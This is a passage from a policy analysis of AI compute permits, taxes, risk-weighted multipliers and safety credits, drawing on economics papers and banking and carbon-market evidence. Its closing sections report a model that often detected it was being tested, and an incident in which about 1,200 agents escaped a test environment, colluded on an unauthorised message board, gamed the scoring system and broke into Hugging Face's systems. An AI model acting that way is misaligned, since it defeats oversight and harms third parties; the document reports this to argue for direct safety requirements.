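where X_s is the compute it uses for safety, and A and α play the same roles as B and β. The last term makes safety harder to achieve as the system gets more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer puts more compute into it. Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 9 is a 90% chance.

Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, everyone pays a cost d. In the main version of the model each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the probability σ that nobody does is the product of their separate chances. Each developer maximises

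σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p).

Jensen and colleagues solved this numerically for the point where no developer gains by changing its plans. When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

Putting the first equation into the second shows why. Safety is proportional to X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ), so a developer that multiplies both uses of compute by c multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). If θβ is bigger than α, performance creates danger faster than safety work removes it, and buying less of both makes the developer safer. If α is bigger, buying less of both makes it more dangerous. (A sentence in the paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but the abstract, the formal claim and the figure all agree.)

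The table shows one case on each side for two identical developers. Both cases use α = β = 0.5, as in the paper's figure, and d = 0.5. A is set so that the risk of disaster starts at 19%, and then the price of compute quadruples.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster | rises from 19% to 23% | falls from 19% to 17% |
| Safety's share of compute spending | rises from 33% to 40% | falls from 50% to 42% |
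| Compute used for safety | falls by 71% | falls by 77% |
| Compute used for performance | falls by 78% | falls by 70% |

In both cases, the share of spending that goes to safety moves in the opposite direction from safety. When θ is 0.5, developers even spend about 17% more on safety, but each dollar buys a quarter as much compute. A regulator who judged a permit scheme by developers' safety budgets would be wrong about its effect on safety in both cases.

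Nobody knows which column is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got bigger. If α and β are about equal, a higher price helps only if θ is above 1. They give driverless cars as an example of a product for which θ may be low or even negative, because only safe systems sell. θ could easily be high for catastrophic misuse, since a model that is better at biology is also more useful to someone making a weapon. A higher price is also more likely to help if safety research depends mainly on people, because α would then be small. α may rise if developers hand more safety research to AI systems, which need compute to run.

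The regulator could lower the risk by charging only for performance compute. In the same equations, if the price of performance compute quadruples and the price of safety compute stays the same, the risk falls from 19% to about 15% even when θ is 0.5. The risk falls for any θ above zero. But someone would then have to decide which jobs count as safety work, and developers would save a lot of money by relabelling performance jobs as safety work. Dean and Larsen propose counting any job that improves capabilities as capability research, which would make the exemption fairly narrow.

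### Cheaper compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues also let the regulator charge developers different prices. If one developer's compute is cheap enough, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster. Its rivals can't keep up, so it can stop racing and put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy can instead raise the risk, because unless θ is low, the favoured developer initially uses the discount to race harder. They warn against applying intuitions from very large subsidies to moderate ones.

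Which developer it is safest to subsidise, if any, depends partly on how strongly performance conflicts with safety. In one set of simulations, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and whoever gets the subsidy pays half price. When the conflict is weak and either developer could cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the one that is behind, which would otherwise cut corners on safety to catch up. When the conflict is moderately strong, it is safer to subsidise the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces competitive pressure. When the conflict is very strong, the safest policy is no subsidy.

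Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is often the wrong choice. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising its rival is better, but if their views differ only a little, the subsidy can make a disaster more likely. If "safety-conscious" means fearing a disaster more, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried developer, because it would compromise more on safety than its rival if it fell behind.

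Jensen and colleagues checked these results at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them, and their model assumes that developers choose once and can't enter or leave the race. The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that wanted more capability for its own sake would keep pursuing it after its rivals had stopped competing. A regulator that made one company unbeatable would also create the concentration of power that many people fear from AI.

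A permit market is a poor way to deliver such a subsidy, because extra free permits make a developer richer without making its next unit of compute cheaper. To do that, the regulator would have to offer a discount that applied only to the developer's own use.

### A cap on running models

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their scheme because they think a cap on all AI computation would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

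The benchmarking formula described earlier determines how many permits a company gets. A company's output is the number of operations it performs, and the benchmark is a standard amount of power per operation. With no adjustment, a company that performs 100 units of operations under a benchmark of 0.9 permits per unit gets 90 permits. If it needs only 0.8 permits per unit, it can do the same work and sell 10. If it needs a full permit per unit, it has to buy 10 or cut back to 90 units.

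Their theorem compares a company's choices with and without the scheme. Without it, the company chooses the number of operations x that maximises

−x^(−k) − ax,

where the first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more operations, and a is the cost per operation. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With the scheme, every operation also uses up a permit that the company could have sold for b, so the best choice becomes

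x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is always smaller. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company's operations fall from 10 units to about 7.1.

The proof treats the permit price and the free allocation as fixed. In the proposal, however, the allocation depends on how much computing the company does, perhaps averaged over two years. A company that uses more compute now would therefore receive more free permits later, which weakens its incentive to cut back.

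The theorem also doesn't address safety, because no term in it stands for harm, testing or security. Companies often run extra software to screen a model's answers for dangerous content, and that uses operations too, so a company could meet its allowance by screening less. Bornstein and Bedi's aims are efficiency and access, and they don't claim that the theorem covers safety. Citing it as evidence that permits make AI safer would be a mistake.

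### Taxes, and developers who disagree about the danger

A tax on compute raises r, as a permit price does, so the condition θ > α/β applies to it too. The size of the tax also matters. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries, so the tax would come to about $16 million a year. The chips for the same work would cost $3.6 billion. A tax that small would hardly change what developers do, although the electricity estimate leaves out training and may be low for models that reason at length.

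Faivre and Cen (2026) make a practical case for taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Senate can pass one through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, while most safety bills would need a supermajority. The revenue could pay for the inspectors and experts that direct rules depend on. But Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other kinds of AI governance, not a substitute.

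A Pigouvian tax, the textbook way to make a company take harm to others into account, charges it for the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show how this can fail when developers and regulators disagree about risk. Suppose a developer would earn 50 from releasing a model. The regulator expects the release to cause 100 of harm, and the developer expects 20. If the government charges for harm after it happens, the developer expects a bill of 20 and releases the model.

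Charging the regulator's estimate of 100 in advance would stop the release, but a charge works less well for the earlier decision of how many people to test the AI on. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial release reveals how harmful the AI is but can also harm people. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people. To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, but every developer would have a reason to sound pessimistic because optimists would pay more.

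When beliefs are private, the regulator in the model does best by limiting the trial to a set number of users and then using the results to decide whether to allow a full release. A single per-user tax rate generally can't do as well. A tax that confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the approved numbers could, but it would effectively be a mandate. Weitzman studied a different problem, in which the regulator is unsure how much it costs to reduce the regulated activity.

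The result depends on the regulator's judgement, because the economic model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. It also includes only one developer, so there is no race, and it covers releasing an AI model rather than training it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and the government can enforce payment. Even so, their argument is a problem for compute permits. A permit's price settles at whatever one more unit of compute is worth to developers, regardless of anyone's estimate of harm, and a developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe will probably bid more.

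Ordinary market pressure works better against small, frequent failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Those businesses lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice, so competition pushes them to invest in safety, generally beyond the level that would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't capture all the benefits. A legal minimum raises investment, though a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

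### Harm that no developer could pay for

Even a developer that agreed with the regulator about the danger could ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that takes the same 1% risk can expect to lose at most $10 billion, about 1/3,400 of the harm, and no one could collect even that amount if everyone died.

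Guerreiro and colleagues model a tax that can't exceed the developer's sales revenue. Under that limit, charging for harm after it happens fails even when everyone agrees about the risks. Charging for expected harm in advance leads to the right final release decision but the wrong trial size, while testing followed by approval still works. Insurance may not cover the remaining harm, since they report that major insurers are trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

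Bornstein and Bedi suggest, in passing, that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if a model causes no safety problems within a set time. This would give them a reason to avoid moderate harms, but no company could deposit anywhere near $34 trillion.

Compute permits have an advantage over liability because developers pay for them before anything goes wrong, whether or not they believe the danger is real. But a careless developer pays the same for a permit as a careful one.

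### When rivals slow down by choice

Several economists have asked whether companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks, might slow down without being forced to. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to be enough to slow them. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the US and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

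*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. A compute cap takes resources away, so it should delay AGI but could raise or lower the risk. Jensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, so the ambiguity probably isn't specific to the first.

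Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when pacing can hold up without compulsion. Two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and they can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Let h be a constant risk that would make a permanent race worth as much to the firms as the actual, changing risk does. Let m be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and n the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Starting level with safety, the firms face three possibilities:

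- if h < (1 − g)(m − n), they race, and permanent pacing can't last
- if h is between (1 − g)(m − n) and (1 − g)m, either racing or pacing can last
- if h > (1 − g)m, pacing can last, and a strategy of always racing can't.

With m = 2, n = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At h = 0.9 both firms would prefer to pace, but they can still end up racing because neither wants to be the only one that slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

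The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk the public would find unacceptable. This is a strong argument for mandatory safety requirements when the risk to the firms is modest but the risk to the public is large. A permit price might help by making racing less profitable, which is roughly like lowering m and therefore both cutoffs. The model doesn't test this, because it assumes development costs nothing. A cap tight enough to hold both firms to speed g would keep capability in step with safety, whatever the firms preferred.

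Secrecy makes voluntary pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay of L. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can survive only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A public registry of permits might also help by showing who was preparing a large run, but a reporting rule could provide the same information without any trading.

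### More time for safety research

Supporters of a cap can reply that it can help safety without changing how developers divide their budgets. Universities and governments also do safety research, and if the cap doesn't slow that work, slower capability progress gives them more time to finish it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes technical safety research less likely to succeed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

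In Fudenberg and Koh's set-up, if capability advances by 1 unit a year and safety by 0.5, capability is 2 units ahead after four years. If a cap slows capability to 0.6 units a year, the gap is only 0.4 units. Given the growth figures discussed earlier, a fixed cap on training compute would give safety researchers about 14 extra months for each tenfold gain in effective compute, even if no company increased its safety spending.

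The reply assumes that the cap doesn't slow safety research as well. If it halves the speed of both safety and capability research, it only delays the same gap. The gap is 1 instead of 2 after four years, but it is 2 after eight years, when capability reaches the level it would have reached in four without the cap. This could happen because safety researchers need compute and often learn most from the newest models. Money from a permit auction could pay for their compute, although they would also need permits if the cap covered their experiments.

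It also matters when the delay occurs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that, from the point of view of people alive today, the best plan under many assumptions is to move quickly to AGI-level capability and then pause briefly. If that is right, a steady cap imposes much of the delay too early. The regulator could instead issue many permits now and very few later, but developers allowed to save the early ones could keep training through the pause.

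## Permits weighted by how safe a developer is

Joel Christoph's February 2026 scheme would require a careless developer to hold more permits than a careful one for the same run. Of the current proposals, it builds safety most directly into a compute market. Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies how tools like tradable permits can improve safety incentives, according to his World Economic Forum profile.

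The regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute and signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs. Independent evaluations then inform each developer's risk multiplier, a number that raises or lowers the permits it needs per unit of compute:

permits owed = compute used × risk multiplier.

The multiplier sets how many permits a developer needs for each unit of compute. Christoph gives no figures for it, but in an invented example, a run of 100 units would need 100 permits at a multiplier of 1.0, 70 at 0.7 and 140 at 1.4. Developers can lower their multiplier by investing in evaluations, security and safeguards against misuse. Random audits and escalating penalties discourage cheating. Christoph sees permits as only one layer among several.

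Multipliers could fix the most obvious problem with trading, which is that it can move compute to less secure developers. Suppose Birch sells 70 permits to the less secure Alder. Without multipliers, the sale moves 70 units of compute to Alder. With multipliers of 0.7 permits per unit for Birch and 1.4 for Alder, Birch gives up 100 units and Alder gains only 50. Total danger stays the same, but only if Alder's compute is twice as dangerous per unit, as the multipliers assume.

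It isn't clear what evaluators should assess, because a developer needs its permits before a run starts, when the new model doesn't exist yet. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier from the developer's previous model, then refund permits or demand more once evaluators have tested the new one. But if the new model is dangerous, demanding more permits at that point would be too late to prevent its training. Evaluators could instead assess the company's security and procedures. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed a similar idea for audits on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Brundage's auditing institute wants auditors to focus on the organisations that build AI models rather than on individual models. A multiplier for the whole company would be available before the run, but it would be a poor guide to what the next model could do.

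### What a lower multiplier is worth

If permits cost $2 million each, cutting the multiplier on a 100-unit run from 1.0 to 0.7 saves 30 permits, or $60 million. The saving is the same if the developer got its permits free, because it can sell the spare ones. In general, the saving is

p × x × (m₀ − m₁),

where p is the permit price, x is the size of the run, and m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers before and after the improvement. The developer will spend up to $60 million to get the lower multiplier. This is a real incentive, and an ordinary permit market doesn't provide it.

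The $60 million does not depend on how much harm the improvement prevents. The developer will therefore pay for a $50 million measure that satisfies the evaluators, even if it prevents only $5 million of harm. It won't pay for an $80 million measure that would prevent $5 billion of harm unless it has some other reason to.

Developers would have the right incentive to reduce risk if the permit price equalled the expected harm from one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1.0. For catastrophic risks, this price could be extremely high. Suppose a 100-unit run has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the United States. At the value that American policymakers put on a life, the expected harm is $3.4 trillion, so each permit would have to cost $34 billion. Nobody would train anything at that price, so it would amount to a ban. Cutting the risk by 30% would be worth about $1 trillion, roughly 17,000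 times what the developer would save if permits cost $2 million each.

The permit price also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If a recession or an oversupply of permits pushed it from $2 million to $200,000, the reward for the same improvement would fall from $60 million to $6 million. A price collapse like Europe's in 2007 does little harm to a carbon market, because a low price usually means emissions are already under the cap. A low price for compute permits wouldn't mean models had become safer, yet it would remove most of the reason to invest in safety. The regulator could set a minimum permit price to prevent this.

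The reward also depends on the size of the run. A security upgrade that costs $50 million and lowers the multiplier to 0.7 is worth buying for a 100-unit run but not for a 50-unit run, where it would save only $30 million. This may be about right if large runs are more dangerous, but it is a problem if smaller developers' models are also worth stealing.

Multipliers reward a developer only for making its own runs safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety research as building knowledge that reduces every later hazard. If a lab published such knowledge, its rivals could use it too, but the lab would receive no permits for the danger it had prevented elsewhere. The paper's reference lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. To double its safety research, it could cut capability research to 45%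 or the customers' share to 40%. A multiplier based on safety effort would reward both options equally, although only the first takes compute away from developing stronger models.

### More compute from the same permits

When developers get lower multipliers, the same number of permits allows more compute. With 1,000 permits and an average multiplier of 0.7, developers can use

1,000 / 0.7 ≈ 1,429 units.

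If hazard is proportional to compute, total danger falls only if the hazard per unit has fallen by more than 30%.

| True fall in hazard per unit | Total danger, compared with 1,000 units before |
|---|---|
| None | 43% higher |
| 20% | 14% higher |
| 30% | The same |
| 50% | 29% lower |

Even a perfectly accurate multiplier wouldn't reduce total danger. If the danger per unit of compute falls by 30% and the multiplier falls by 30%, developers use the whole improvement to train more. The scheme then caps total danger instead of compute. This is arguably what a regulator should want, because society gets more AI for the same danger. But supporters can't cite developers' safety work as evidence that the world is getting safer.

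A lower multiplier encourages developers to take more care with each unit of compute, but it also makes each unit cheaper. At $2 million a permit, a developer with a multiplier of 0.7 pays $1.4 million per unit, so it will probably train more. Insurance has a similar problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates how carefully people act from how much they do, for example how carefully someone drives each mile and how many miles they drive.

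A regulator that wanted danger to fall could issue fewer permits. With an average multiplier of 0.7, issuing 700 permits would keep compute at 1,000 units. But the regulator would have to predict the average before the evaluators had finished. If it issued 700 permits and the average turned out to be 0.5, developers could use 1,400 units. The regulator could instead give smaller discounts, for example by lowering a multiplier by 30% when hazard falls by 50%. Total danger would then fall by 29%, but developers would have less reason to make the improvement.

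The 30% figure depends heavily on the assumption that hazard is proportional to compute. If hazard instead rises with the square of a run's size, and developers use the extra permits to make every run 43% larger, each run becomes about twice as dangerous. Safeguards would then have to remove more than 51% of the hazard to compensate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses a different model, in which the risk from training comes from each step up in capability, however quickly the developer takes it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, 43% more compute adds only about 15% of that amount, and a fairly small improvement in safety might be enough to offset it. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth, so the regulator would largely be guessing when it set the discounts.

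### Hidden compute and hidden risk

A developer can avoid buying permits by hiding compute. Let q be the probability that the regulator detects a hidden unit, and F the total penalty for it, including any permits the developer has to buy afterwards. With a multiplier of 1.0, hiding doesn't pay if

q × F ≥ p.

If auditors inspect one run in five and find hidden compute in half of the inspections where it exists, the chance of detection, q, is 10%, so the penalty must be at least ten times the permit price. If a permit costs $2 million, the minimum penalty is $20 million per hidden unit, or $2 billion for a run that hides 100 units.

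Multipliers make the condition harder to meet for the developers who matter most. Each hidden unit saves m × p, so the condition becomes

q × F ≥ m × p.

With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of $14 million per unit would deter Birch, whose multiplier is 0.7, but deterring Alder, whose multiplier is 1.4, would take $28 million. The less safe a developer is, the more it gains by hiding compute, so the regulator should make the penalty proportional to the multiplier. The penalty should also rise with the permit price. In the Los Angeles pollution market, permit prices rose more than tenfold in 2000, which would have made a penalty fixed in dollars much too weak.

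Escalating penalties, which Christoph proposes, may be too lenient for a first offence. Suppose the penalty is three times the permit price for a first offence and thirty times for later ones. If 10% of offences are detected, a first-time offender expects to pay only 0.3 times the permit price. The threat of later penalties will deter a company that expects to need permits for many years, but it will do much less to deter one that hopes to win the race with a single enormous run.

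Very large penalties also don't deter companies that can't pay them, which Trout calls "judgment-proof". If the chance of detection were 1%, deterring a developer from hiding 100 units would take a penalty of $20 billion, which would bankrupt most start-ups. The condition also assumes that the developer could have bought the permits instead. If rivals refuse to sell, hiding a run is worth everything the run would earn.

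Christoph is right that auditing at random can be cheaper than watching every run, provided the penalties are large enough. Hidden compute leaves physical traces, such as chips and electricity bills. A developer that reports its compute honestly but exaggerates its safety is harder to catch. Getting a multiplier of 0.7 instead of the 1.0 it deserves saves the developer $60 million on a 100-unit run. If the regulator has a 2% chance of proving the exaggeration, the penalty has to be $3 billion to deter this. A court would probably hesitate to impose that over a disagreement about how to interpret a safety test.

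### What banks did with risk weights

Christoph compares his multiplier with the risk weights in bank regulation, and says that financial regulators already manage the trade-offs between measuring risk, preventing gaming and enforcing the rules. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the basic rule,

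capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%.

A bank must hold €8 of capital against a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100%, and €5.20 if the weight is 65%. Capital is expensive, so banks want low risk weights for the same reason developers would want low multipliers.

The first international agreement, Basel I, set a few broad risk weights in 1988. Banks responded by choosing riskier loans within each category, since these paid more interest and needed no extra capital. From 2007, the second agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. Supervisors had to approve the models, and a bank had to show it had used a model for at least three years.

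Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how this worked in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans over in stages, so for several years the same firm could have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined how much capital it had to hold, and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet affect its requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year.

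Banks reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year when the estimate affected their capital requirements. Using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or about 76%. The underreporting was worst where it saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, firms defaulted almost ten times as often as reported. In the quarter rated riskiest, where a lower estimate saved relatively little, they defaulted only 1.2 times as often. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower probabilities than other banks did for the same firms.

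The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, perhaps by leaving out unfavourable information about a borrower when it was hard to verify. They don't accuse the banks of fraud. The problem was mainly in new loans. The estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the new rules began to apply, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had.

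If AI developers' multipliers were too low by the same 22% to 29%, total hazard would be 28% to 41% higher than the regulator intended, again assuming that hazard is proportional to compute. Similarly, German banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks.

Christoph's scheme would use independent evaluators, whereas banks designed their own models. Behn and colleagues would expect less bias if supervisors supplied the models, but doubt this would solve the problem, because banks would change their behaviour to suit whatever model applied. Supervisors also missed the bias in the banks' own models, despite being heavily involved.

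The other difference is that bank supervisors could eventually check the estimates against what happened. Behn and colleagues had data on 237,985 loans under the new approach. If developers do 20 high-stakes runs a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the regulator can expect one catastrophe in 50 years. It could never tell from the record whether a developer's true risk was 0.1% or 0.07%, and so whether its multiplier should be 1.0 or 0.7. Evaluators could count smaller failures instead, such as attempted thefts or users who get past a model's safeguards, but these might be a poor guide to catastrophes.

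Evaluators are also less independent if developers can choose them. Suppose three honest evaluators would give the same developer multipliers of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. They are right on average, but the developer will hire the first one. Behn and colleagues consider a similar explanation for part of their results, which is that the bank most optimistic about a firm may win its business. The regulator should therefore assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

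Pricing by risk can work when the risk is easy to see. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property owners responded to rising insurance premiums by making improvements, such as new roofs, to negotiate better rates. An insurer can inspect a roof and has many past claims to learn from. It also loses money if it underestimates the risk, whereas an evaluator who sets a multiplier too low may lose nothing.

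Even insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage them to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance could still make frontier AI much safer, but only if the government intervenes. He favours a carefully designed mandate and a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. A single insurer doesn't need to underprice risk to win business. The same reasoning supports having a single body set the multipliers.

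Behn and colleagues take their results as support for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, and for later reforms that limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital. A compute regulator could similarly use three multipliers, say 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, and refuse to go below 0.8. Even if every developer exaggerated its safety enough to get the lowest multiplier, total compute could exceed the number of permits by at most 25%. But broad categories would bring back the problem with Basel I, because a developer would do only enough to reach a category.

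### Credits for safety measures

A regulator could reward safety measures with credits instead of multipliers. Carbon offsets work this way. Someone who protects a forest or installs a wind turbine earns credits for the emissions this supposedly prevents, and a polluter can sometimes use those credits in place of permits. Christoph himself lists "questionable offsets" among the failings of carbon markets.

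A credit should reward only a reduction that is additional, one that wouldn't have happened without the money from selling credits. If a company was going to build a wind farm anyway, paying it for the avoided emissions doesn't reduce emissions any further, but it does let the buyer of the credits pollute more.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Of the 972 million credits covered, about 812 million probably didn't represent real emission reductions. Real reductions backed 68% of credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The studies found no statistically significant reductions from wind farms in China or better forest management in the United States. They covered only about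 a fifth of all credits issued, but Probst and colleagues cite other research that found similar problems in other types of project.

They calculate the share of credits that a project really earned as

A × I / C,

where C is the number of credits issued, I is the reduction the project achieved, and A runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of it was additional. Suppose a developer receives 100 credits for safety measures that prevent as much danger as 40 units of compute would cause, and that it would have taken 60% of those measures anyway. Then A is 0.4, I is 40 and C is 100, so the share is 16%. The developer can use 100 more units of compute, but the credits have prevented only 16 units' worth of danger.

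The offset projects failed in several ways that AI developers could easily repeat. The American forest projects earned credits by comparison with the average forest in their region. Most of the landowners who joined had cut fewer trees than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. If a regulator set its baseline at the industry's average security, the developers with the best security would likewise earn credits for continuing as before.

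The Chinese wind farms earned most of their money from selling electricity, so the credits probably made little difference to whether anyone built them. AI developers similarly have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights from competitors and to stop their chatbots embarrassing customers. Credits for such measures would mostly pay for things developers already do.

Some Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying a waste gas called SF6, and abruptly produced more of it when doing so would earn them more credits. Their waste rose to as much as 85 times a standard estimate. A developer could likewise present an early version of a model with weak safeguards, then earn credits for fixing it.

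Approved independent auditors had checked the projects before they received credits, so auditing alone didn't prevent the problem. Even academic researchers struggled to agree on what would have happened without the projects. Two teams studied the same 26 projects to prevent deforestation, and both found that most of the credits didn't represent real emissions reductions, but their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4).

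HFC-23 did best partly because a factory has no commercial reason to destroy the gas unless someone pays it or orders it to. This suggests that a regulator should give credits only for safety measures that bring the developer no commercial benefit, such as defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service when ordinary security would satisfy customers. A short list of such measures would be much safer than a general offer of credits for safety work. But if the regulator can identify a few clearly worthwhile measures, it could simply require them.

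Multipliers don't depend on additionality as credits do. A credit rewards a change in behaviour, so the regulator has to estimate what the developer would otherwise have done, whereas a multiplier requires only an estimate of how dangerous the developer is now, though that is also hard. If Birch was already careful before the scheme began, its compute is less dangerous, so requiring fewer permits is reasonable even if the scheme didn't change its behaviour. The regulator only has to account for existing safety levels when it sets the cap, because if the average multiplier is 0.7 on the first day, 1,000 permits allow 1,429 units of compute. A regulator that wants to put safety into a permit market should probably use multipliers rather than credits.

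### Whether the evaluation is already a direct requirement

Every developer in Christoph's scheme needs a multiplier, which comes from an evaluation. If a developer can't get permits without being evaluated, the evaluation is a direct safety requirement, because the developer can't pay to avoid it. The market therefore depends on a direct requirement instead of replacing it.

A defender of the scheme can reply that the evaluation only measures safety, and that each developer still decides how safe to become based on the price of permits. Suppose two developers each plan a 100-unit run, and lowering the multiplier from 1.0 to 0.7 would cost one of them $20 million and the other $90 million. A uniform standard would make both improve, at a total cost of $110 million. With permits at $2 million each, the first developer makes the improvement, and the second pays $60 million for the 30 extra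 permits it needs without the improvement. The second developer remains more dangerous, but it holds more of the limited permits, which leaves less compute for everyone else. The scheme is therefore a real alternative to a uniform safety standard, and it could save a lot of money.

The regulator could also make the evaluation optional and assign a multiplier of 3 to any developer that refused it. A 100-unit run would then need 300 permits, which would cost $600 million instead of $200 million. This would remove the direct requirement, but a rich company could pay an extra $400 million to keep the regulator from finding out what its model can do. A company that suspected its model was dangerous would have the most reason to pay.

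The reply is therefore right about how much safety developers provide, but not about testing. The reply also weakens the original case for compute permits, because Christoph's multiplier brings back the "subjective judgements" that he wanted to avoid by measuring compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that training compute is an even less direct indicator of risk than a model's capabilities are, so in a weighted scheme most of the information about danger has to come from the evaluation.

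That evaluation also has to be more precise for a multiplier than for a minimum standard. Evaluators have to estimate how much more dangerous one developer is than another, across the whole range, rather than only whether each developer meets the standard. Each difference of 0.1 in the multiplier is worth $20 million on a 100-unit run. Existing safety tests may be good enough to identify a developer with unacceptable security, but they probably cannot distinguish a multiplier of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

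Finally, a multiplier makes a run more expensive but doesn't prohibit it. At a multiplier of 5, a 100-unit run needs 500 permits, which cost $1 billion, and several AI companies could afford that. If the evaluators have found a serious chance of catastrophe, the regulator needs the power to block the run even if the developer can pay for the permits.

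## Direct safety requirements alongside a compute cap

Holding permits doesn't provide protections such as the power to block a run, containment (keeping a model inside the computers where its developer put it), secure storage of model weights, or tests before release.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without needing compute permits to train it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix this security problem before they train more powerful models.

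Tests protect people only if someone can act on the results. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator with the power to halt a release could have demanded better evidence first.

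### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can act on a computer, for example by running code) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it.

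OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

Suppose a permit scheme had covered the research model, with the earlier invented figures of 100 units for the run and $2 million per permit. OpenAI would have paid $200 million or given up the run. If it had paid, the test environment would have had the same flaws, and the agents could have escaped in the same way.

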